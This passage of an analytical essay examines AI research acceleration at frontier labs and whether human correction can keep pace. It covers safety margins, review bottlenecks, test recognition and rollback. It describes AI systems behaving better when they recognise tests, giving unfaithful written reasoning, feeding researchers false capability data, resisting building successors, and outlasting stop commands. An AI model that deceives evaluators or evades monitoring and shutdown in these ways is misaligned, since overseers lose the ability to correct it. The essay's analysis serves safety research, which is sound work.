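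The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Staff at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the removed material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict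 reviewed the member's work.

METR's estimate is still better evidence than what Anthropic had published before. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

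The difference between just under 2 and just over 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the newer findings show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report from Anthropic on its pace and where it stands under the policy.

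Forecasters had expected a smaller speedup. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR had published a simple model forecasting 99% automation of AI research around 2032, about five years later than Todd's extrapolation.

### Bottlenecks in compute and experiments

Even after the pace of research doubles, it may not double again if something else begins to hold research back. Suppose a company's development cycle takes ten weeks, four of which go to training runs that AI can't shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the cycle would take four weeks, so the company would be at most two and a half times as fast.

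METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant one that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in this view, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. thezvi goes further than METR's evidence supports, concluding that there are no clear bottlenecks and that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

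Experiments are the most plausible bottleneck, because a researcher with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test ten of them is not much better off with a thousand ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where R&D compute is the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. When METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, it meant the computing power used to train models, not R&D compute.

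If AI doubles the effective amount of research labor and the company doubles its R&D compute to match, progress doubles. The extra labor alone would have raised it by only about 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that once this compute is counted, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half, though one could reply that AI caused the purchase. If he is right, limits on R&D compute would slow the loop even as AI systems became better researchers, and he thinks his argument favors regulation that sets such limits.

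The same formula casts doubt on the productivity claims. If employees were 12 times as productive and R&D compute stayed the same, progress would be almost four times as fast, about double METR's estimate. Measures of output can also overstate productivity. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In a METR research note, Kwa argued from the same figure that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. These claims are compatible because an eightfold increase in code may add far less to research than an eightfold increase in productivity would.

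Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. He wrote before METR published its figures for unreleased models. Those figures raise the estimate of Anthropic's pace, but they measure growth in benchmark scores. They don't show how much each gain contributes to further gains, which Naam, Burtsev and Cunningham's group are all trying to estimate.

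### Whether AI systems would want successors

All these models assume that AI systems will do the research if they can. The law professor Peter Salib disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that most systems capable of improving themselves would have good reasons not to, because a more capable successor would threaten the original the way superhuman AI threatens people. The successor might have different aims, and the original might be unable to stop it. A system that cared about its own aims would therefore face the alignment problem before it built a successor.

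The argument applies only to systems that have aims of their own, foresee the danger and have a choice. Claude works on its successors because Anthropic assigns it the work, and people decide whether to train the next model. Much of the loop could therefore close before any system was able to object. A system might also go ahead despite the danger if it expected a competitor to build something more capable anyway.

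Salib's argument also no longer holds once a system knows how to give a successor its own aims. That could be worse for people, because a misaligned system would no longer have a reason to hold back from building successors, and those successors would inherit its misalignment.

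## When correction falls behind improvement

A fast improvement loop makes recovery harder only if people can't correct failures at a matching speed. Recovery therefore depends on the correction time, which runs from the start of a failure to its completed repair, and on the time until the system can block its own correction, for instance by defeating its monitoring or copying itself to machines its developers don't control.

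The safety margin is the number of capability doublings left before that point. If every doubling takes equally long, people can still correct a failure as long as

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to repair < safety margin × doubling time

The steps on the left sometimes overlap or are skipped. For example, diagnosis did not add to the five days OpenAI took to withdraw the GPT-4o update.

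### A worked example

The safety margins of real AI systems are unknown, so the numbers below are assumed, only to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a system is three doublings away from being able to block its own correction. Suppose people need four months to notice a failure, then one month each to diagnose it, decide what to do and repair it, for a total correction time of seven months.

| Doubling time | Next three doublings, in months | Time until the margin runs out | Seven-month correction |
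|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at four months | 4, 4, 4 | 12 months | In time |
| Constant at two months | 2, 2, 2 | 6 months | Too late |
| Four months at first, then 0.8 times the last | 4, 3.2, 2.6 | About 9.8 months | In time |

These figures assume the failure starts while the whole margin is left. If it starts one doubling later, constant four-month doublings still leave enough time for the correction, at eight months. The shrinking doublings leave only about 5.8 months, which is too little.

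If doubling times keep shrinking, they eventually become shorter than any fixed correction time. Suppose a much faster organization completes the whole cycle in one month. After seven doublings, at about month 16, the next doubling takes only 0.84 months, so the system more than doubles in capability while people correct a single failure. They can still succeed if stronger defenses have kept the margin at three doublings, which then take about two months. After eleven doublings, at about month 18, three more take less than a month, so people can no longer finish the correction in time. Physical limits would soon stop this pattern, as in Chalmers's argument about speed.

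Acceleration on this scale is possible in theory. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of AI taking over all AI research, if the returns to research stayed at their estimated past levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, so a margin that looks like a year today would last only that long.

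It is less clear whether the correction time would stay fixed, because AI might help people find and repair faults faster. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. They add that time pressure could make people careless or lead them to make poorly informed decisions. People might then respond sooner but choose the wrong repair.

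People don't have to finish a repair before the deadline if they can stop the system first. With two-month doublings, the seven-month correction came a month too late, but noticing the failure and deciding to act took only five of those months. If people then paused every copy of the system and every successor with the same fault, they would do so a month before the deadline and could take as long as they liked over the diagnosis and repair. Noticing the failure took four of the five months, so noticing it twice as fast would bring the pause forward by two months. A faster diagnosis would not bring it forward, because diagnosis can wait until after the pause.

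### The latency requirement from safety engineering

Safety engineers have derived a similar requirement for much shorter periods. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) analyzes a generic AI company whose staff use an AI coding agent on the company's own software. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

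Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no single part has broken. They reached the requirement in four steps:

1. They listed six losses that the company would find unacceptable, including the loss of human control over its infrastructure or code.
2. They identified eight hazardous states that could lead to such losses in bad conditions. In one of them, the AI system works faster than the oversight process can detect a problem and intervene.
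3. They inverted this hazard to get a requirement: for any safety-relevant action, detection and intervention must be faster than the system.
4. They worked out what the company should do if it fails to meet the requirement. It must detect the gap and then slow the system down, or hold back its outputs, until oversight catches up. If losses have already occurred, it must stop the system, audit everything the system did during the gap, repair the harm and change the design before restarting.

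As written, the requirement compares a delay with a speed, which have different units. The sensible reading is that people must be able to detect and stop an action before it does serious harm. The requirement is a design goal, not evidence about how any company performs, because it comes from inverting a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and have not confirmed that the hazards occur in practice. They call their results exploratory and accept that other analysts might have listed different hazards.

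The public documents suggest the requirement is hard to meet. Where they give a figure for the delay between the end of an interaction and human review, it is about 30 minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic both described monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, and some sessions last a day. If monitoring happens only then, a harmful action in the first minute of a day-long session could go unreviewed for more than a day. By then, the company may have added the agent's code to its software. Automated filters that immediately block dangerous actions would help, but only with actions they recognize.

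An order to stop an agent can come too late for several reasons. The warning may sit in a queue. Staff may overlook it among thousands of routine records, or recognize the danger but have to wait for approval. By the time the order arrives, other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful output, and stopping the agent does not remove it from those systems. A hasty repair can also introduce new faults.

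Decisions may take especially long if nobody knows who should make them. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name an executive who can approve a model's temporary internal use before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict a model afterward. Companies may have assigned that authority without saying so publicly.

A company can meet the latency requirement and still run out of safety margin, because the requirement covers single actions over minutes or hours, while the margin covers successive models over months. Its staff might stop every harmful action within a minute and then train a successor that they can't stop. Conversely, a model that has not improved for a year can still leak private data in seconds, before anyone could intervene. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work for AI agents.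 This is clearest for irreversible actions.

### What a doubling measures

The condition treats capability as one number, but published doubling times measure different things. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put the doubling time of AI capabilities at roughly four months, based on the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Lermen estimates 3.7 months for effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Computing power doubles about every seven months and efficiency about every eight. These growth rates add (1/7 + 1/8 ≈ 1/3.7), so effective compute doubles faster than either. Neither the four-month nor the 3.7-month figure measures how close a system is to being able to block its own correction.

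Burtsev measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. If the cost halves, capability has doubled. He stresses that this is a local measure of research ability, not a universal scale of intelligence. A system could become much cheaper at writing code without getting better at deceiving a monitor, or it could learn to deceive monitors in a single generation while its average score hardly changed.

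Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics or hacking, long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. This is reassuring if the field is mathematics, but a system that is superhuman at hacking may already have one of the main skills it needs to escape oversight, even while its scores on general benchmarks still suggest a wide safety margin.

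Capability also reaches users in jumps. If a company replaces its model with one that is two doublings better, a margin of three doublings shrinks to one on the day of the switch. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related danger, in which a new model arrives overnight while monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. Anyone who planned around a steady doubling time would overestimate how long they had to adjust.

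### A margin that depends on its surroundings

How capable a system must be to block its own correction depends partly on the people and machines it would have to overcome, so better defenses enlarge the margin. Suppose a company strengthens its safeguards by the equivalent of one capability doubling every four months. If the system's capability doubles at the same rate, the margin stays constant. If capability doubles every two months, the margin shrinks by one doubling every four months. A margin of three doublings then lasts a year, compared with six months if the safeguards had not improved.

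Whether defenses can keep up varies by field. Chan, Winter and colleagues think that attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI in cybersecurity, which is largely digital. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer each vaccine dose. The same AI system could therefore leave defenders a wide margin against one kind of attack and almost none against another.

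The margin can also shrink while the model stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards could weaken together over weeks or months, as staff grant more exceptions to the access rules, switch off alerts that have never caught anything, and write more code without adding reviewers. Each change is reasonable by itself, but the same pressure for productivity drives them all, so several safeguards might miss the same fault. This is a prediction based on the structure of a typical company, and internal data would be needed to show whether it is happening.

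People may also misjudge how much margin they have. In Lermen's scenario, the system feeds researchers false data that makes its capabilities seem to grow more slowly than they do, so the researchers would overestimate the margin just as it ran out. A company that plans to use its whole estimated margin has no allowance for such errors, so it should aim to finish corrections well before the calculated deadline.

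### Failures that nobody notices

If nobody notices a failure, its correction time has no limit and the condition can't hold, however slowly the system improves. The growing volume of AI-generated work makes unnoticed failures more likely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that this volume could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work too difficult for experts to understand. Experts can only find faults in work they review, and Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the companies' own figures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the companies.

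A flaw in research code can also pass into a model trained with that code. Bodkin and colleagues note that such a flaw may be undetectable, and that repairing it is expensive because the developer has to retrain the model.

Developers could record how long faults take to find. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose regular retrospectives that count the defects in AI-generated work and compare the counts by how closely people had checked it. Bodkin and colleagues list time to discovery, broken down by severity, among the measures for such reviews, and note that it is available only after the damage. The measure also excludes faults that nobody has found. If people find nine faults after a month each and never find a tenth, the average recorded time is one month, which excludes the fault that matters most.

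A fast loop can lengthen the correction time as well as shorten the time available. Suppose people discover a fault after six months. One successor may have inherited it if a new generation of the system appears every six months, but six may have inherited it if a new generation appears every month. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends checking how far a correction reaches into what later systems kept or derived from earlier ones. Replacing the original faulty model would not correct its successors or clean the training data it generated for them.

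### Why speed alone does not decide the outcome

Many failures have no deadline of this kind, because the harm doesn't grow with capability and the system never gets closer to blocking its correction. OpenAI took longer than one four-month doubling to correct GPT-4o's milder sycophancy, but could still correct it because the model could not prevent its own replacement. The harm depended on how many people used the model and for how long, not on how quickly newer models improved.

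Even when AI greatly speeds up its own development, there is some time for correction. In the fastest of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, human-level AI leads to superintelligence in 0.45 years, or a little over five months, compared with 72 years when AI does not speed up its own development. If a system could block its correction only once it was superintelligent, a correction that began at human level could be finished in time if it took one month, but not if it took six. If the system could block correction much earlier, even one month might be too long.

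Even when AI systems improve slowly, they can fail in ways that people can't repair. If a developer fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further) without keeping a copy of the earlier weights, it can't simply restore them. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) notes that a way to undo the change must then be generated and approved, which may not work even if the next model is years away. The study proposes that AI systems should change themselves without human approval only if people can undo the change and tests have shown that the automatic checker is reliable. Dependence on an AI system can also prevent a safe shutdown, however slowly the system improves. Carlucci and colleagues propose building the system so that rollback and shutdown always remain possible.

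Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control does not depend on an intelligence explosion. They use "Handoff" for the process in which AI companies delegate their research to AI agents, including reviewing the work and eventually making the decisions. An agent with the authority to approve a model's release or weaken oversight of other agents could obstruct a correction without becoming more capable, so the safety margin could fall to zero without a single doubling. According to them, people still make the most consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to deploy a model, so this part of the margin is still under human control. They expect competition to push companies to give up that control.

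## Noticing a failure when AI does most of the work

In the worked example, people needed four of the seven months to notice the failure. Noticing could take longer when AI agents do research inside a company, because the agents can write far more than the staff can read.

### How much there is to read

Lermen estimates the size of this gap for a company that runs 10,000 AI agents as researchers. Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

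1. Each agent writes 1,000 tokens a second, so 10,000 agents write 10 million tokens a second.
2. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the agents write about 860 billion tokens a day, or roughly 10^12.
3. A person reads 250 words a minute. In a 40-hour week, 1,000 people who do nothing but read get through 600 million words. Averaged over seven days, that is about 86 million words a day, or roughly 10^8.
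4. If one word counts as one token, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

The token rate is the weakest assumption. It comes from a 2025 announcement by the chipmaker Nvidia that its Blackwell chips had passed 1,000 tokens a second for a single user, with one model. That was a speed record, so it is a poor guide to the average. Agents also have to wait for experiments to finish, although Lermen assumes that other agents would use the computing power in the meantime.

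| Tokens per second, per agent | Tokens per day, all agents | Output compared with what 1,000 people can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 860 billion | 10,000 times |
| 100 | 86 billion | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 8.6 billion | 100 times |

If the agents wrote 100 tokens a second, the readers could cover 0.1% of the output instead of 0.01%. They could read all of it only if the agents wrote one token every ten seconds.

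Other assumptions understate the gap. Code and technical arguments take longer to read than ordinary prose, and people who read for 40 hours a week have no time to investigate what they find. If they spent only a quarter of that time reading, the ratio at 100 tokens a second would rise from 1,000 to 4,000. Lermen also expects the number of agents to grow with the world's AI computing power, which doubles about every seven months. At that pace, output grows tenfold in about 23 months, so even if the assumed token rate is ten times too high, output would reach the estimated level in less than two years.

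OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. That is about 25 agent-hours per person per day, compared with 240 in Lermen's scenario. If those agents wrote 100 tokens per second, they would still produce about 9 million tokens per human workday, roughly 75 times the 120,000 or so words one person can read in that time. The real ratio is probably lower, since agents spend some of their running time waiting for other programs.

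Reading only an agent's finished code and final results works if any fault is visible there. It lets a reviewer skip the rough work and abandoned attempts that take up many of the agent's tokens, much as managers don't read every note their staff write. But if an agent runs an experiment twenty times and reports only the best result, the report may look fine, and only the records of the other nineteen runs would reveal the problem.

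Summaries can hide the same fault. A summary that closed a 10,000-fold gap could include only one word for every 10,000 words of work, and people would have to trust the AI system that decided what to leave out.

### Reading a sample

Reviewers can check a random sample of records instead of reading all of them. Suppose each record independently has a probability *p* of containing a certain fault. The probability that a sample of *n* records contains at least one faulty record is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This reaches 95% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If reviewers recognize only a share *q* of the faults they see, they need to check about 3/(*pq*) records for a 95% chance of noticing one.

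| How common the fault is | Records needed if reviewers recognize every fault | If they recognize half | If they recognize one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

If each record takes ten minutes to check, 3,000 records take 500 hours, or twelve and a half weeks of work for one person. Three million records would take 1,000 people just as long. If those people recognized only half of the faults, they would need 25 weeks, which is longer than a four-month doubling time.

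Sampling therefore works well for common faults. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same calculation to audits in which researchers have to explain their AI-assisted work without help from AI. If 25% of projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Random sampling is much worse at catching a single event. If exactly one of a million records shows an agent doing something catastrophic, reviewers have to read 950,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it.

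Reviewers can find rare faults by reading fewer records if they know where to look. Suppose a filter selects 1% of the records and that 1% contains 90% of the faults. A fault that occurs in one record in a million then occurs in about one in 11,000 of the selected records, so reviewers need to read about 33,000 records instead of 3 million. But whoever builds the filter has to know what the fault looks like. OpenAI's investigators were watching for fraud in early 2025, and that did not help them notice users in distress.

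### Human review of AI-written code

Programmers have long checked each other's work, so code review offers the best evidence on how people cope when AI produces much more of that work. In code review, colleagues normally read a programmer's proposed change before it goes into the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output of completed changes within a year. The researchers examined 196,212 changes made between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of new changes as AI-written.

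The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%.

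The percentage of changes that people reviewed fell even though they reviewed more than twice as many. For every 100 changes the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 in April 2026. People reviewed about 210 of those, up from 89, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 100.

Reviewers still scrutinized AI-written work. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval.

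The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that their measures miss many defects and all outages. The measures are weaker still as evidence about oversight, because people undo a change after noticing that something is wrong with it. The share of undone changes would also stay flat if new faults went unnoticed.

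This was one company, unusually keen on AI, and it makes customer-support software rather than AI models. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organizations with AI projects, which is closer to AI research. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors' code output rose by a median of 183%. Meanwhile, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. The two trends roughly cancel out, which is consistent with reviewers writing about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code.

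Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved. The share of ordinary changes that people reviewed held steady at about 80% where no AI use was detectable and was only somewhat lower where AI use was detectable. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share fell from about 50% to under 30%. Part of that drop came from a shift in which projects were active, since the drop was smaller among projects active throughout.

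Less direct evidence supports this. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI in which teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more changes and took 91% longer to review them. A survey of developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that handing some of the reviewing to AI removes the difficulty. The survey does not rule out that AI reviewing helps, because teams may turn to AI reviewers when they already have too much to review.

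Fewer figures are available from inside AI companies. Anthropic, which has called human review a bottleneck, now has Claude check every proposed code change. Anthropic estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people or later checks to catch.

At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both. These two accounts may not represent the whole company, and OpenAI's data show that its researchers still step in often. More than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four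 to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But a researcher who steps in because a program crashed may not understand its code.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Adding reviewers would help less if they stopped paying attention. People who watch a reliable automated process tend to check it less over time, which is called automation complacency. The standard review of the research is Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which predates today's AI agents. Lermen expects the effect to be stronger in AI research, where work is hard to spot-check, and adds that frequent false alarms also make people complacent.

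Reviewers have little reason to stay alert when faults are rare. Someone who checks 20 records a day would see a one-in-1,000 fault about once every 50 working days, and a one-in-a-million fault about once every 200 years.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people get out of practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, all of which code reviewers need to do.

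Complacency is not inevitable, however. Mosier and colleagues found in 1996 that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. Some evidence also suggests that experienced users of AI agents change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, which does not require approving every action.

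Users still have to notice a problem before they can step in. They most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these problems are visible on the screen. The figures don't show how often users caught an agent doing something harmful that looked like normal work.

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check agents' work in time. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, he suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognize how serious it is. The share of changes that a human approved is a poorer measure, because someone can approve a change in a second without reading it.

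### Why a clean test result can mislead

Tests find only the failures they were designed to find, and they can go out of date as models improve. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) argues that human evaluation can't keep pace with a self-improving system and proposes automating evaluation too. People might then learn of a failure only if the automatic evaluation detected it.

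Another problem is that a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. Lermen collects the evidence that models can tell the difference. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro transcripts from tests and from real use. Its score of 0.83 means that, given one of each, it would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that among models with public weights, larger ones were better at recognizing tests.

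Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real tasks, recognizes a share *r* of tests and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. By the sampling formula, developers then need about 3/(*p*(1 − *r*)) tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If *p* is one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests when the model recognizes none, 6,000 when it recognizes half and 300,000 when it recognizes 99%. More testing can make up for a reviewer who misses half the faults, but if the model recognizes every test, no number of tests will reveal the fault.

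Real models only partly fit this worst case. When Anthropic tested its Mythos Preview model, measurements of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized a test in about 29% of transcripts. Suppressing that internal signal made misaligned behavior only modestly more common, so the ordinary test results were somewhat too favorable but still useful. Xiong and colleagues (2025) found a bias in the opposite direction, with reasoning models more likely to give unsafe answers when they appeared to be in a test. A developer can't simply correct a test score without knowing the direction of its model's bias.

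### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or a monitoring program can read it. The reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, while the final result might reveal nothing. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and researchers from most of the major AI companies called this kind of monitoring a real but fragile opportunity for safety.

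A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only if it reflects what led to the action. Lermen cites research showing that models do not always put their reasoning into words, and that the written version becomes less faithful as models grow larger and more capable. The Mythos Preview tests point to the same gap. The model mentioned being in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, while internal measurements indicated that it recognized one in 29%. The two methods measure different things, so the exact difference means little, but someone who read only the text would have concluded that the model hardly ever noticed it was being tested.

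The text may also become harder to read even if nothing is being hidden. Some researchers are developing models that do part of their reasoning without readable words, which could make them more efficient. An AI system assigned to make its successor faster might adopt such a method simply because it works. A company that wants to keep its models' reasoning readable would then have to notice the change before the new model went into use, and turn down the improvement.

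## Reverting, retraining and pausing

Once people notice a failure, they can revert to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen calls an alignment failure unrecoverable when none of these will work any longer. Reverting is usually the fastest, because nobody has to understand the fault first. Retraining can keep the newer model's other gains, but someone has to find the cause. Pausing gives people time to revert or retrain before the fault does more damage, but it doesn't repair the fault.

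### Finding a sound version

Reverting replaces the faulty model with an earlier saved version. This restores the old behavior exactly, including any faults, and loses every improvement made since.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that a newly discovered fault may also exist in earlier versions that passed their tests, because nobody was testing for it then. They recommend examining saved versions to see when the fault first appears. Suppose a company has kept 17 versions, and a new test finds the fault in the newest but not in the oldest. Testing the middle version shows which half to search next, so four more tests are enough to find the last version without the fault. The search can go wrong if the fault comes and goes between versions, or if the model recognizes the test and behaves well.

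The company also has to score every version with the same grader (the automated test or model that rates the output), because scores from different graders can't show whether the model got worse. A stricter grader may give a higher risk score to an unchanged model, while one that has adapted to the model's output may have become too lenient.

Outside developers may be unable to revert to an earlier model even if the company that made it can. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave developers access to the changing version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to bring the same improvements to a fixed, dated version. It withdrew the changing version on 17 February 2026. When Wu was writing, the newest fixed version available was from November 2024. Developers who had built a product around GPT-4o's behavior in 2025 therefore had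 no matching version to return to, even if OpenAI had kept one.

Finally, the company has to stop the faulty model everywhere it is running. Carlucci and colleagues list several ways a stop command can fail even when the agent isn't trying to resist. An agent may have started other programs that keep running after it stops, or the company's infrastructure may have moved it to a machine the operator doesn't know about. The agent may also still hold a login credential issued before the company reduced its permissions.

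### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI controlled every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it still needed two attempts to remove the model. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, according to Wu, listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance on the model among GPT-5's improvements. So the replacement was partly a safety fix. Many users objected, and Altman admitted that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, as quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. OpenAI soon restored the model for paying users. Altman announced this the following Tuesday, five days after the removal, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

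Bringing back an older model had been a repair in April 2025, but in August it partly undid one.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the protest on the social network X. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One user with a creative business said that losing it without notice was a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how most users felt.

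*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Such a model would be harder to correct even if it weren't trying to protect itself. The protests over GPT-4o don't prove that this happened, since some users were mainly angry about losing a work tool or having no choice of model.

OpenAI then tried to limit the harm while keeping GPT-4o. In September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. In November, the OpenAI researcher roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, but it stayed in ChatGPT for another three months.

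OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after first removing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were protesting again. This time OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice and had adapted GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to provide some of what people had missed. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Dependence on the model had therefore mostly faded within six months, but users had newer models to move to, and giving up a faulty model is harder if every newer one has the same fault.

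### Dependence on the newer system

Software can also depend on a model. Suppose a company's new model can read far longer documents than the old one, and its engineers rebuild their software to use this ability. The old model still works, but the rebuilt software can't run with it.

Carlucci and colleagues want rollback and shutdown to remain possible at all times. If a dependency prevents either, they would require the company to detect it and restore its ability to roll back or shut down before the AI system does any more safety-relevant work. If the dependency has already led to losses, the company would also have to cut the system off by other means, such as isolating its network or revoking its credentials, and redesign the setup before using it again. A company could check whether it meets this requirement by occasionally switching the system off under controlled conditions, but it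 might prefer not to because the test interrupts work.

The same problem could affect a whole society. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that step-by-step AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems and end in an existential catastrophe. They think present trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, even without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI system.

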